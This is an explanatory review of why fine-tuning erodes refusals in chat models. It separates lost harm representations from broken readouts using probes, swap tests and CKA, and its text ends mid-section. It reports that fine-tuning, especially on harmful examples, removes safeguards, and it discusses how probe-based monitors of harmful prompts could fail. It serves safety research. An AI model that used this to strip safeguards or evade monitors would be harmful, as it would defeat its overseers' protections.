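# Representation forgetting and readout forgetting in the erosion of refusal behavior

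## What happens when a language model loses its refusals?

Chat assistants based on large language models decline some requests. If a user asks for help poisoning someone, for example, the assistant will usually refuse. Developers train models to refuse late in the training process, and further training can undo this. After a finished model is trained on new data, a process called fine-tuning, it often answers requests that it declined before. This can happen even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Researchers have documented the effect since 2023, in open models and in at least one commercial model. They still disagree about how common it is in ordinary use and about what is lost inside the model when it happens.

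### From a prompt to the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by looking up a learned vector for each token of the prompt. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives the rule in one line:

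$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

Here $h^i$ is the vector that enters layer $i$, and $F^i$ is the function the layer has learned. A *hidden state* is the vector a model holds at one token position after one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it is a list of about four thousand numbers, and a prompt of fifty tokens produces fifty such lists at every layer.

The one-line rule is a little too simple, because part of each update comes from other positions in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits the layer into two blocks. The attention block takes a weighted mixture of the hidden states at the current position and all earlier ones, and adds it to the current position. This is how a word near the start of a prompt can affect the hidden state at its end. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. One can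 think of it as a set of pattern detectors, each of which adds a stored vector when its pattern appears.

After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an *unembedding matrix* $W_U$. The product is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = h^L W_U, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

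(Most models also rescale the hidden state just before this step.) The model samples a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A refusal begins when tokens such as "I" or "Sorry" score higher at the first position of the answer than the tokens that would open a helpful reply. No component of this architecture is dedicated to refusing. Because each block adds its output to that of earlier blocks, the logits are a sum of the blocks' contributions, as Ferrando and colleagues show. A late block can therefore outweigh what earlier blocks contributed without erasing it.

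### How developers train refusals and researchers score them

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, including text about dangerous things, but gives it no particular tendency to refuse. Safety training adds that tendency. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, describes two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with model answers. Some of these prompts are adversarial, and others are borderline prompts that look risky but deserve a reply. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Meta includes borderline prompts because it tracks both the violation rate (unsafe answers) and the false refusal rate (harmless requests declined), since a model could avoid all violations by refusing everything, but would then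 be useless. Meta also found that its 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B model to reach comparable safety.

Developers no longer aim only for refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. Asked how car thieves operate, such a model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but omit the details needed to carry them out. Counting refusals would make this model look less safe than it is. Research on erosion mostly concerns small open models, mainly from the Llama and Qwen families, for which refusal is still the standard safe answer.

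To measure safety, researchers run a model on a fixed set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests and pass each response to a judge, usually another language model. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[\text{judge labels the response to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

The term "attack success rate" comes from research on deliberate attacks, but it is also used when a developer fine-tunes a model on homework questions with no intent to attack it. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a vague or evasive answer may be neither a refusal nor unsafe. A model can also over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured over-refusal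 with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process.

Judges that score harmfulness can fail badly on fine-tuned models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen models tended to answer everything in quiz format, so a harmful request might get a single-character reply. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled many of these replies unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training, but these mislabeled replies make the increase hard to trust. Even on coherent text, two judges could disagree about the direction of change. Between the first and fifth pass over the training data, Llama Guard's harmfulness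 score for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell, while a second judge found that the model complied with more of the requests.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that the responses in the new data become more probable. In *full fine-tuning* every weight may move. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to selected weight matrices:

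$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 16 leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Developers use LoRA mainly because it takes less memory and computation than training the full matrix.

Most later work on lost refusals starts from the experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. Fine-tuning on one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from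 0.3% to 16.1% in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it somewhat less in both models.

Harmful fine-tuning, in which the training data contain answers to harmful requests, did far more damage. A hundred such examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 91.8%. That result is not very puzzling, since the new data directly contradict the old. The effect of benign fine-tuning is harder to explain, because Alpaca contains almost nothing about harmful requests, yet the model's responses to them change.

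Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate (ASR) on the harmful instructions from the 2023 study rose from 6.2% to 75.4% with full fine-tuning but fell to 2.4% with LoRA. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%. All figures after fine-tuning are means of two runs.

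| Guo and colleagues: model and measure | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ASR | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 68.2% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ASR | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% | 50.6% | 71.7% |

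The Llama results alone do not show that refusals are uniquely fragile, because the model lost other abilities too. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered its general-knowledge score by almost 14 points, and after 5,000 examples it did little better than chance on MMLU. The Qwen results are better evidence of a selective loss, because the model's MMLU score fell by fewer than 5 points while its ASR rose by 56.

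LoRA's protection weakened with more data, at least for Llama. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size from the full fine-tuning runs, so the restriction to a small correction may not fully explain the protection. Qi and colleagues found that more aggressive training settings on the same Alpaca data mostly produced higher harmfulness rates. Differences in settings may partly explain why their whole dataset did less harm to Llama-2 than 100 examples did to its successor.

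Some benign fine-tuning does little lasting harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA throughout and picked the version of each model that performed best on its new task, as a practitioner would. The harmfulness rate of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 5.1% to 6.9% after training on school mathematics, and fell from 5.1% to 3.6% after training on science questions with worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can still remove a model's refusals, sometimes with very little data, and neither the content of the data nor the intention behind it reliably predicts when this will happen.

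### Forgetting, or something else?

Researchers often classify the loss of refusals as *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. The same weights serve both skills, and training on the new skill changes them without protecting the old one. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second. The aim is to learn the second task while keeping the error on the safety data about the same. Qi and colleagues had already suggested forgetting as one possible cause, along with the possibility that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

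"Forgetting" here means a drop in performance, which doesn't show what the network has lost. Similarly, if a person stops answering letters in French, the missing replies don't show whether they have forgotten the language or only stopped writing back.

Researchers can look beyond a language model's answers by inspecting its hidden states. One tool for this is a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes hidden states as input. Researchers collect the hidden states $h$ that the model produces at one layer for many harmful and many harmless prompts, then fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the harmless ones. If the probe also correctly sorts prompts not used in the fitting, the hidden states contain the distinction in a form that a single weighted sum can detect. Because the probe doesn't use the model's answers, it can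 succeed even on a model that complies with every request.

After its hundred Alpaca examples, the Llama model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests, with an ASR of 75.4%. Its hidden states may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, such as a request for a nerve agent from a request for a cake recipe. This is *representation forgetting*. Or the hidden states may separate them as well as ever, but the later computation no longer turns the difference into a refusal, which is *readout forgetting*. The ASR is compatible with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

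Chat models with their refusals intact already give some reason to take the possibility of a broken readout seriously. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined such models and found that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused. Leaving out those added tokens reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%, although the instructions themselves had not changed. So even a model with its refusals intact can recognize harm without refusing. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also separates recognition from refusal, and they place the fault in the last layers.

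How to repair the model depends on whether its hidden states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If they do, the repair only has to reconnect that distinction to refusal. A small set of examples might be enough, and the restored refusals should extend to kinds of harm that the examples leave out, because the hidden states already distinguish those too. If the distinction is gone, the model has to relearn it. A quick repair could then teach the model to refuse little beyond requests that resemble the repair data, and a test drawn from the same categories as that data would not reveal the problem.

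Monitoring also depends on whether a model that has lost its refusals still represents which prompts are harmful. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and then hosts them could run a probe on every incoming prompt and raise an alarm when it detects a harmful one, regardless of what the model writes. If fine-tuning erased that information, the probe would fail along with the refusals it was meant to back up.

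Forecasts of further erosion are the least reliable, because the behavioral results conflict. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that attack success rate (ASR) keeps rising with more training. It went from near zero to nearly 100% within 20 passes over harmful data, and rose more slowly on mathematics and code. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw harmfulness rise in the first pass or two and then fall. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over Alpaca did not necessarily increase harmfulness, and suspected that overfitting had left the model unable to write a good harmful answer. A falling ASR may therefore mean that the model is refusing more often or that it has become less capable. A flat ASR is no more informative, since the hidden states could still be losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The model would then enter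 its next round of fine-tuning with much less of that distinction left than its ASR suggests.

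## How can lost features be told apart from a broken readout?

Researchers first measured the two kinds of loss separately in image classifiers. They worked in continual learning, the study of networks that train on one task after another, and image classifiers suited them because the readout is easy to find. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a last weight matrix, the *head*, turns that list into one score per class. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, write such a network as

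$$f(x) = h(\phi(x)), \qquad h(z) = W_h z + b_h$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the representation of the input $x$, and $h$ is the readout. Researchers can choose any layer as the *dividing layer*. The hidden state at that layer is then the representation, and everything computed after it is the readout. Researchers who study image classifiers usually choose the last hidden layer, so the readout is just the head.

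### Two scores for an old task

Suppose a network learns task $j$ and then trains on other tasks, up to task $i$. Write $A_{jj}$ for its accuracy on task $j$ just after learning it, and $A_{ij}$ for its accuracy on that same task at the end. Both scores use the network's own head. A second pair of scores, $A^{\star}_{jj}$ and $A^{\star}_{ij}$, ignores the head. To get them, researchers freeze the rest of the network and fit a new linear probe to its hidden states on task $j$. This is a *refit probe*, and each version of the network gets its own. Lanzillotta and colleagues then define

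$$\text{shallow forgetting} = A_{ij} - A_{jj}, \qquad \text{deep forgetting} = A^{\star}_{ij} - A^{\star}_{jj}$$

so that a loss shows up as a negative number.

The second quantity is older than its name. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, called it representation forgetting and subtracted in the other order, so that a loss is positive:

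$$W_\theta^{*} = \arg\min_W \mathcal{L}\big(W\phi_\theta(X),\,Y\big)$$

$$\text{representation forgetting} = T\big(W_a^{*}\,\phi_a(X),\,Y\big) - T\big(W_b^{*}\,\phi_b(X),\,Y\big)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and labels of the old task, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $T$ is the accuracy. The subscripts $a$ and $b$ denote the network before and after the new training. For refusals, the old task is to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and decline the harmful ones. The model's refusals give the first kind of score, and a probe for harmfulness gives the second.

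Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's output accuracy. It can include both lost features below the dividing layer and damage to the readout above it, because new training that erases features also makes the network's answers worse. Readout forgetting is the part of the drop that a refit probe recovers.

A linear probe can also score low when the features are still present, because it misses information that no single weighted sum can detect. A readout with several layers might still be able to use that information. This hardly matters for a one-matrix head, because the head is also linear.

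### Why scrambled features cost no information

Davari and colleagues motivate the refit probe with a thought experiment about permuted features. In a simple version, a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is high when a prompt is harmful, and the second is high when a prompt is long. The readout puts all its weight on the first number, and the model refuses when that number is high. If further training swaps the two positions, the readout still uses the first number, which now represents length, so the model refuses long prompts. If length is unrelated to harm, the readout's accuracy on harmful requests is no better than chance.

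No information about harm has gone missing, however. It sits in the second position, and a refit probe puts its weight there and scores as well as the old readout did. The algebra is the same with thousands of features. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity,

$$W\phi(x) = (WP^{\top})\,(P\phi(x))$$

so the weights $WP^{\top}$ reproduce the old outputs exactly from the scrambled features. Any invertible matrix $M$ can take the place of $P$, with $M^{-1}$ in place of $P^{\top}$. A shift of all hidden states by a constant vector $c$ is just as harmless to a refit probe, because a new bias term cancels it:

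$$W\phi(x) + b = W(\phi(x) + c) + (b - Wc)$$

A refit probe is therefore unaffected by any change of this kind. It measures whether the information is still present, but does not measure whether the network's own readout can still use it.

### A worked example with one feature

Suppose a single number in the hidden state carries everything the model represents about harm. For harmful prompts this number follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_H = 2$, for benign prompts one with mean $\mu_B = -2$, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The readout refuses whenever the number exceeds a threshold $t = 0$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Then

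$$\text{refusal rate on harmful prompts} = \Phi(\mu_H - t)$$

$$\text{refit-probe accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{2}\right)$$

The second formula assumes equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so the best cut lies halfway between the two means. Before fine-tuning, both formulas give $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%.

Fine-tuning might raise the threshold to 4 and leave the features unchanged. It might instead lower the feature by 4 for every prompt. This *feature translation* keeps the two groups the same distance apart but moves the harmful group below the fixed threshold. Or fine-tuning might merge the groups, leaving harmful prompts at a mean of −1.9 and benign ones at −2.1.

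| What fine-tuning did | Harmful prompts refused | Refit-probe accuracy | Refused with old features, new readout | Refused with new features, old readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: threshold moved to 4 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Case 2: all features shifted by −4 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Case 3: means merged at −1.9 and −2.1 | 2.9% | 54% | 97.7% | 2.9% |

The three models have almost identical refusal rates, so a safety test based on their answers would not distinguish them. The refit probe identifies the model whose groups have merged, because its 54% accuracy there is little better than guessing. It does not distinguish the moved threshold from the feature translation. Both count as readout forgetting because the information about harm is fully preserved, but fine-tuning did not change the readout in the translated model. Restoring the original readout weights would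 therefore repair only the model with the moved threshold.

Separating these two requires combining a part from before fine-tuning with a part from after it, as in the last two columns of the table. In the first swap, the original model processes a harmful prompt up to the dividing layer, and the fine-tuned model does the rest. With the moved threshold, the refusal rate is 2.3%, because the new readout does not trigger refusal even when the features are intact. With translated features it is 97.7%, because the readout still works. The reverse swap gives the opposite pattern. Researchers call this kind of experiment on language models *activation patching*. They replace a hidden state in one model or run with the corresponding one from another and check whether the behavior transfers too.

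Researchers can approximate half of this test more easily with a *frozen probe*, a classifier they train on the original model and apply unchanged to the fine-tuned one. In the example, the probe would flag 97.7% of harmful prompts after the threshold moved and 2.3% after the translation. But the probe replaces the model's old readout, and in a real network the two may rely on different features.

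Old features restore refusal both in the translated model and in the one with merged groups, so the refit probe is needed as well as the swap to tell whether the new features have lost anything. Real damage may also be split between the features and the readout. If the threshold rises to 2 and every feature falls by 2, refusal again drops to 2.3%, and swapping in either old part alone raises it to only 50%.

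Swaps can mislead when the features and the readout have changed together. If every feature falls by 4 and the threshold also falls by 4, to −4, the model behaves exactly as before. But feeding the old features to the new readout produces refusals for 97.7% of *benign* prompts, and feeding the new features to the old readout produces almost no refusals for harmful ones. Neither result is evidence of a loss. A swap measures how well the two parts fit together, and interpreting it correctly requires refusal rates for both harmful and benign prompts.

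### What image classifiers kept

Davari and colleagues applied the refit probe to standard tests of forgetting. In one test, the network VGG-16 was trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand classes, and then on photos of either 200 bird species or 67 kinds of indoor scenes. The other tests split the CIFAR collections of small photos into successive tasks. SplitCIFAR100 has ten tasks of ten classes each, and SplitCIFAR10 has two tasks of five classes each. None of the networks below used any method to prevent forgetting.

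| Davari and colleagues: old task and network | Output accuracy before | Output accuracy after | Refit probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16, then birds | 71.6% | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16, then indoor scenes | 71.6% | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| SplitCIFAR100, ResNet-18, then nine more tasks | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| SplitCIFAR100, wider ResNet-18, then nine more tasks | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
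| SplitCIFAR10, ResNet, then the second task | 85% | 63.6% | 80.1% |

In every row, the refit probe recovered between two thirds and four fifths of the lost accuracy. On SplitCIFAR100, the standard ResNet-18 was still about 17 points below its original score, and a loss of that size in a safety feature would be serious. The results support a milder view of forgetting, in which most of the old distinction survives in usable form but part of it is lost.

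Output accuracy and probe accuracy also differed on the effect of network size. Making the ResNet four times wider did not improve output accuracy on the first task, which ended near 21% for both versions, but probe accuracy was almost 6 points higher for the wider network. The two measures also differed for Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a well-known method that penalizes drift in the network's old outputs during new training. After the bird task, LwF beat unprotected fine-tuning on ImageNet by 12.7 points at the output but only by 2.7 points under the probe, so most of its benefit came from preserving the match between features and head.

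Unlike refusal, each of these tasks has its own head, and training on a new task leaves the old heads unchanged, so nothing like a moved threshold can occur there. All of the loss must come from hidden states that lost information or drifted out of alignment with the fixed head. A chat model uses one output matrix for everything it writes, and fine-tuning may change that matrix, so its refusals can also fail because the readout itself changed.

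Comparing a probe's score with the network's own earlier score can also mislead. In an online variant of SplitCIFAR100, where the data arrive as a stream, a ResNet-18 scored only 18.6% on the first task right after learning it and 12.2% at the end. A refit probe on the final network reached 39.8%, more than twice the network's own best score. The later tasks had evidently added features that were useful for the first, so a high final probe score does not necessarily mean that old knowledge survived. The formal definition avoids part of this problem by comparing one probe with another, though Hess and colleagues have since objected that this baseline is also wrong.

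Lanzillotta and colleagues examined how the two kinds of forgetting respond to *replay*, in which developers mix stored examples of an old task into the new training data. A small store kept the old classes separable in the hidden states, but preserving output accuracy took a much larger one. The gap between separability and output accuracy closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. The pattern begins to appear in earlier SplitCIFAR100 results from Davari and colleagues. Five stored images per class raised the probe score from 64.8% to 74.2%, and twenty raised it by less than 2 points more. Output accuracy rose from 20.8% to 52.1% with five images and by another 9 points with twenty.

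Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that a handful of stored examples leaves the head underdetermined. Many boundaries classify the stored images perfectly, but most of them are in the wrong place for the rest of the old task. They support this with theorems about very long training. They also found that pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, and that the gap was much larger when all tasks shared a single head. Chat models are pretrained and use a single head, but a result about image classes may not carry over to a rule about which requests to decline.

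### Which layers forget?

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, two years before the refit-probe results, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) investigated where in a network forgetting occurs. They trained three types of image classifier on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and concluded that the layers closest to the output are the main source of forgetting.

They froze the lowest layers during training on the second task, and the network learned that task about as well as it did without freezing. So the lowest layers did not need to change. This is only indirect evidence about forgetting, because it concerns performance on the new task. Resetting layers gave more direct evidence. After training on the second task, they reset the weights of the highest layers, other than the head, to their values from the end of training on the first. Accuracy on the first task rose sharply.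 Resetting the same number of low layers helped much less.

A reset is a swap test on weights that joins the new early layers to the old late layers. If accuracy returns, the old late layers can still use the new early features. In the terms of the worked example, the early features had neither merged nor moved far, and changes in the late layers caused the loss of accuracy.

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran an early version of the refit probe. They fitted a linear model to the network's internal activations after the second task and tested it on the first. The ResNet's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, but the linear model reached 75.9%. They needed a control because a network has far more activations than an image has pixels, and a linear model with enough inputs can separate almost anything. The same kind of model fitted to a network with random weights reached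 only 42.0%.

The 75.9% is not directly comparable with the scores in the table above, because this linear model could use all stages of the network at once. After the second task, it relied more on the earlier stages than before. That fits the claim that late layers forget most, but it also means a good score does not show that the last hidden layer kept the information. A small preprint by Trivedi and Melwani (2026), *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, reports the same pattern across layers, using a separate probe for each block of a ResNet-18. The first three blocks kept 100% to 104% of their original probe accuracy on the first task, and the last block kept 76%. The paper gives two different starting accuracies for that task, 54.8% and 63.0%, so its numbers deserve little weight on their own.

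Ramasesh and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of the process. It keeps the features $g_\mu(x)$ fixed after the first task and lets only the final weights learn. One training step then changes the network's output for an old input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$$

where the first sum runs over the new training inputs $x'$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. $\Theta$ measures how many features an old and a new input share. If they share none, the old output stays where it is however long training lasts. If the two tasks are identical, the output may change but does no harm. Forgetting should therefore be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, and that is what they observed when they blended images and labels from an old and a new task in varying proportions.

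This model describes pure readout forgetting. Its features never change, so a refit probe would show no loss, but the output could still fall as far as the overlap allows. It shows how training on one kind of input can move the threshold for another kind that never appears in the data.

### What a similarity score measures

Besides freezing and resetting, Ramasesh and colleagues used *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which scores the similarity of two representations of the same inputs from 0 to 1. CKA remains common in work on forgetting, and readers can easily mistake it for a measure of how much information survives.

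To compute it, run the same $m$ inputs through the old and the new network and collect the hidden states at one layer as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Then subtract from each column its mean. The linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. (Davari and colleagues and Ramasesh and colleagues both print the norms in the denominator squared, which must be a slip, since a representation would then not score 1 against itself.) There is a more intuitive way to put this. For every pair of inputs, take the dot product of their two centered hidden states, once in the old network and once in the new. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables of dot products. It is high when inputs that lay close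 together before still lie close together.

Rotating or permuting the features, scaling them all by the same factor, or shifting them all by a constant does not change the CKA score. In the worked example, the translated model refuses 2.3% of harmful prompts, yet its CKA with the original is exactly 1, because centering removes the shift that broke the readout. CKA is also 1 after the threshold moves, since the features stay the same. A perfect score therefore does not rule out either readout failure.

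CKA can also be low when no feature is lost. The feature in the worked example has a variance of 5 over equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Suppose the model also represents an unrelated feature, such as prompt length, with a variance of 1. If fine-tuning multiplies the length feature by ten, CKA falls to 0.24, but a refit probe for harm would still score 97.7%.

The opposite error, a high CKA score despite a lost feature, is worse for safety. If the length feature has a variance of 100 from the start and fine-tuning erases the harm feature altogether, CKA is still 0.999. High-variance features largely determine the score, and whether a prompt is harmful may account for only a small share of the variation among hidden states.

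Davari and colleagues encountered the milder of these errors when they repeated the SplitCIFAR10 experiment with the same models and training procedure and compared their probe results with the published CKA scores. In the last block of the ResNet, CKA was 0.22, which suggests near-total change, but the refit probe's accuracy had fallen only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In the block before it, CKA was 0.31 and the probe had lost about 1 point. One block of the VGG network had a much higher CKA of 0.66, but its probe had lost 6 points. CKA also doesn't distinguish improvement from loss. Two early ResNet blocks became slightly more useful for the first task after training on the second, but their CKA scores showed only that they had changed a little.

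CKA overstated the severity of the change, but this criticism doesn't undermine the evidence that late layers change most, since the probes also lost the most accuracy at or near the top.

### A swap test that points the other way

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2023) describes a case in which the early layers caused the forgetting. It reports that deep image classifiers tend to divide into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, build features that a linear classifier can separate almost as well as the full network can. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress those features without adding much accuracy. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel starts at about the seventh or eighth of 19 layers.

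They then trained a VGG-19 on two five-class tasks from CIFAR-10 and recombined its parts. They tested each task with its own head.

| Masarczyk and colleagues: extractor taken | Tunnel taken | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| after first task | after first task | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| after first task | after second task | 92.5% | 58.0% |
| after second task | after second task | 50.8% | 93.9% |
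| after second task | after first task | 50.7% | 93.7% |

Exchanging the tunnel made almost no difference. The old extractor worked as well with the new tunnel as with its own, and putting the old tunnel back on the new extractor recovered none of the lost accuracy. Ramasesh and colleagues had restored much of the accuracy with essentially the same reset, a conflict that Masarczyk and colleagues point out. Differences between the networks may explain some of it. The 2020 VGG had ten convolutional layers with 16 to 128 channels, whereas the VGG-19 had sixteen with 64 to 512, and extra depth and width tend to lengthen the tunnel. The tunnels were also interchangeable only because both tasks had five classes. When one task had more classes than the other, the tunnel from the task with fewer classes performed poorly on the other task.

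In the worked example, this pattern of swaps fits both a feature translation and merged groups. A probe refit on the new extractor distinguishes the two, and it reached 74.4% on the first task. The damage was therefore mixed. A new linear readout at that layer could recover about 24 of the 41 points lost, and the information behind the rest was either gone or no longer linearly available.

The result depended heavily on where the probe was placed. Masarczyk and colleagues also retrained the head on top of the new extractor and the old tunnel, which reached only 56.1%. Probing only the last layer would have suggested that the features were nearly as bad as the output. A probe about ten layers earlier finds much of the information intact, and the layers in between discard it. Whether the same network counts as a case of representation forgetting or readout forgetting therefore depends on which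 layer is chosen to divide the representation from the readout.

### Can a linear map bring the old features back?

A refit probe asks only whether some linear boundary still separates the old classes. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, asked for more, namely whether the old hidden states themselves can be reconstructed from the new ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on successive image tasks, kept a copy from before each new task, and fitted a linear map from the new hidden states to the old ones:

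$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}_x \,\lVert W h_{\text{new}}(x) + b - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2$$

They then applied a frozen probe, trained on the old hidden states, to the map's output. If further training had only permuted, rotated or shifted the features, the map would undo the change and the frozen probe would work again.

With ordinary training on two CIFAR-10 tasks, the network's accuracy on the first fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. The linear map restored most of the lost probe accuracy, both here and on a harder set of images. Recovery was incomplete for every training method tested except LwF, under which accuracy had fallen only from 91.4% to 90.8%. A small nonlinear network did no better than the linear map. Over a sequence of ten tasks, the map recovered less and less under some methods, including ordinary training.

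The remaining gap does not quite prove that information was lost. A linear map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear classifier on the new hidden states, so in principle a refit probe can always match it and may beat it. The map also has to reproduce every feature of the old hidden state, including those irrelevant to the task, and its errors may fall on the few that matter. If the map succeeds, the old information must still be there, but a partial failure is consistent with either lost features or a broken readout.

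Filus and colleagues also studied forgetting at a finer level than whole tasks, using *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few patterns from a long learned list. Some of these patterns respond to recognizable things, such as penguins or brown furry animals, and the paper treats them as stand-ins for concepts. After the second task, many patterns that had been active on the old images stopped activating. The linear map reactivated a good part of them. For the rest, the researchers used a classifier to try to predict from the new hidden states when each pattern would originally have been active.

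By this standard no concept was lost entirely, but the standard is lenient because a concept counts as lost only if the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, is exactly zero. One of the paper's examples of a surviving concept has an F1 of 0.28. The scores also varied widely between concepts within the same network, so a good average, or a good score on the whole task, can hide a few concepts that have become nearly unreadable. Similarly, a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts in general could miss the loss of one particular kind of harm.

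## Where does the readout begin in a model without a refusal layer?

A chat model has no counterpart to an image classifier's head. It writes "I can't help with that" with the same layers and vocabulary scores it uses for a cake recipe. To separate representation forgetting from readout forgetting in such a model, researchers have to choose where the readout begins, and as with the VGG-19, that choice can determine which kind of forgetting they find.

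### Every layer is a possible border

Let $H^\ell$ stand for all the hidden states after layer $\ell$, one for each token of the prompt $x$. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before it, so one can cut the model after any of them:

$$H^\ell = \Phi_\ell(x), \qquad P(\text{next token}) = R_\ell(H^\ell)$$

$\Phi_\ell$ is the first $\ell$ layers, and $R_\ell$ is the rest of the model, including the unembedding matrix. Choosing $\ell$ as the dividing layer makes $H^\ell$ the representation and $R_\ell$ the readout. The model computes the same thing for every choice of $\ell$, so its behavior gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

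With the border before the first layer, the representation is just the text of the prompt. Fine-tuning cannot erase a request for a nerve agent from its own text, so every lost refusal would count as readout forgetting. With the border after the final probabilities, there is no readout left, and every lost refusal would count as representation forgetting. Between these extremes, the information in $H^\ell$ can only shrink with depth. Moving the border to a later layer can therefore turn readout forgetting into representation forgetting, but never the reverse. (A linear probe at a single token need not follow this rule, because later layers may gather scattered information into that token.)

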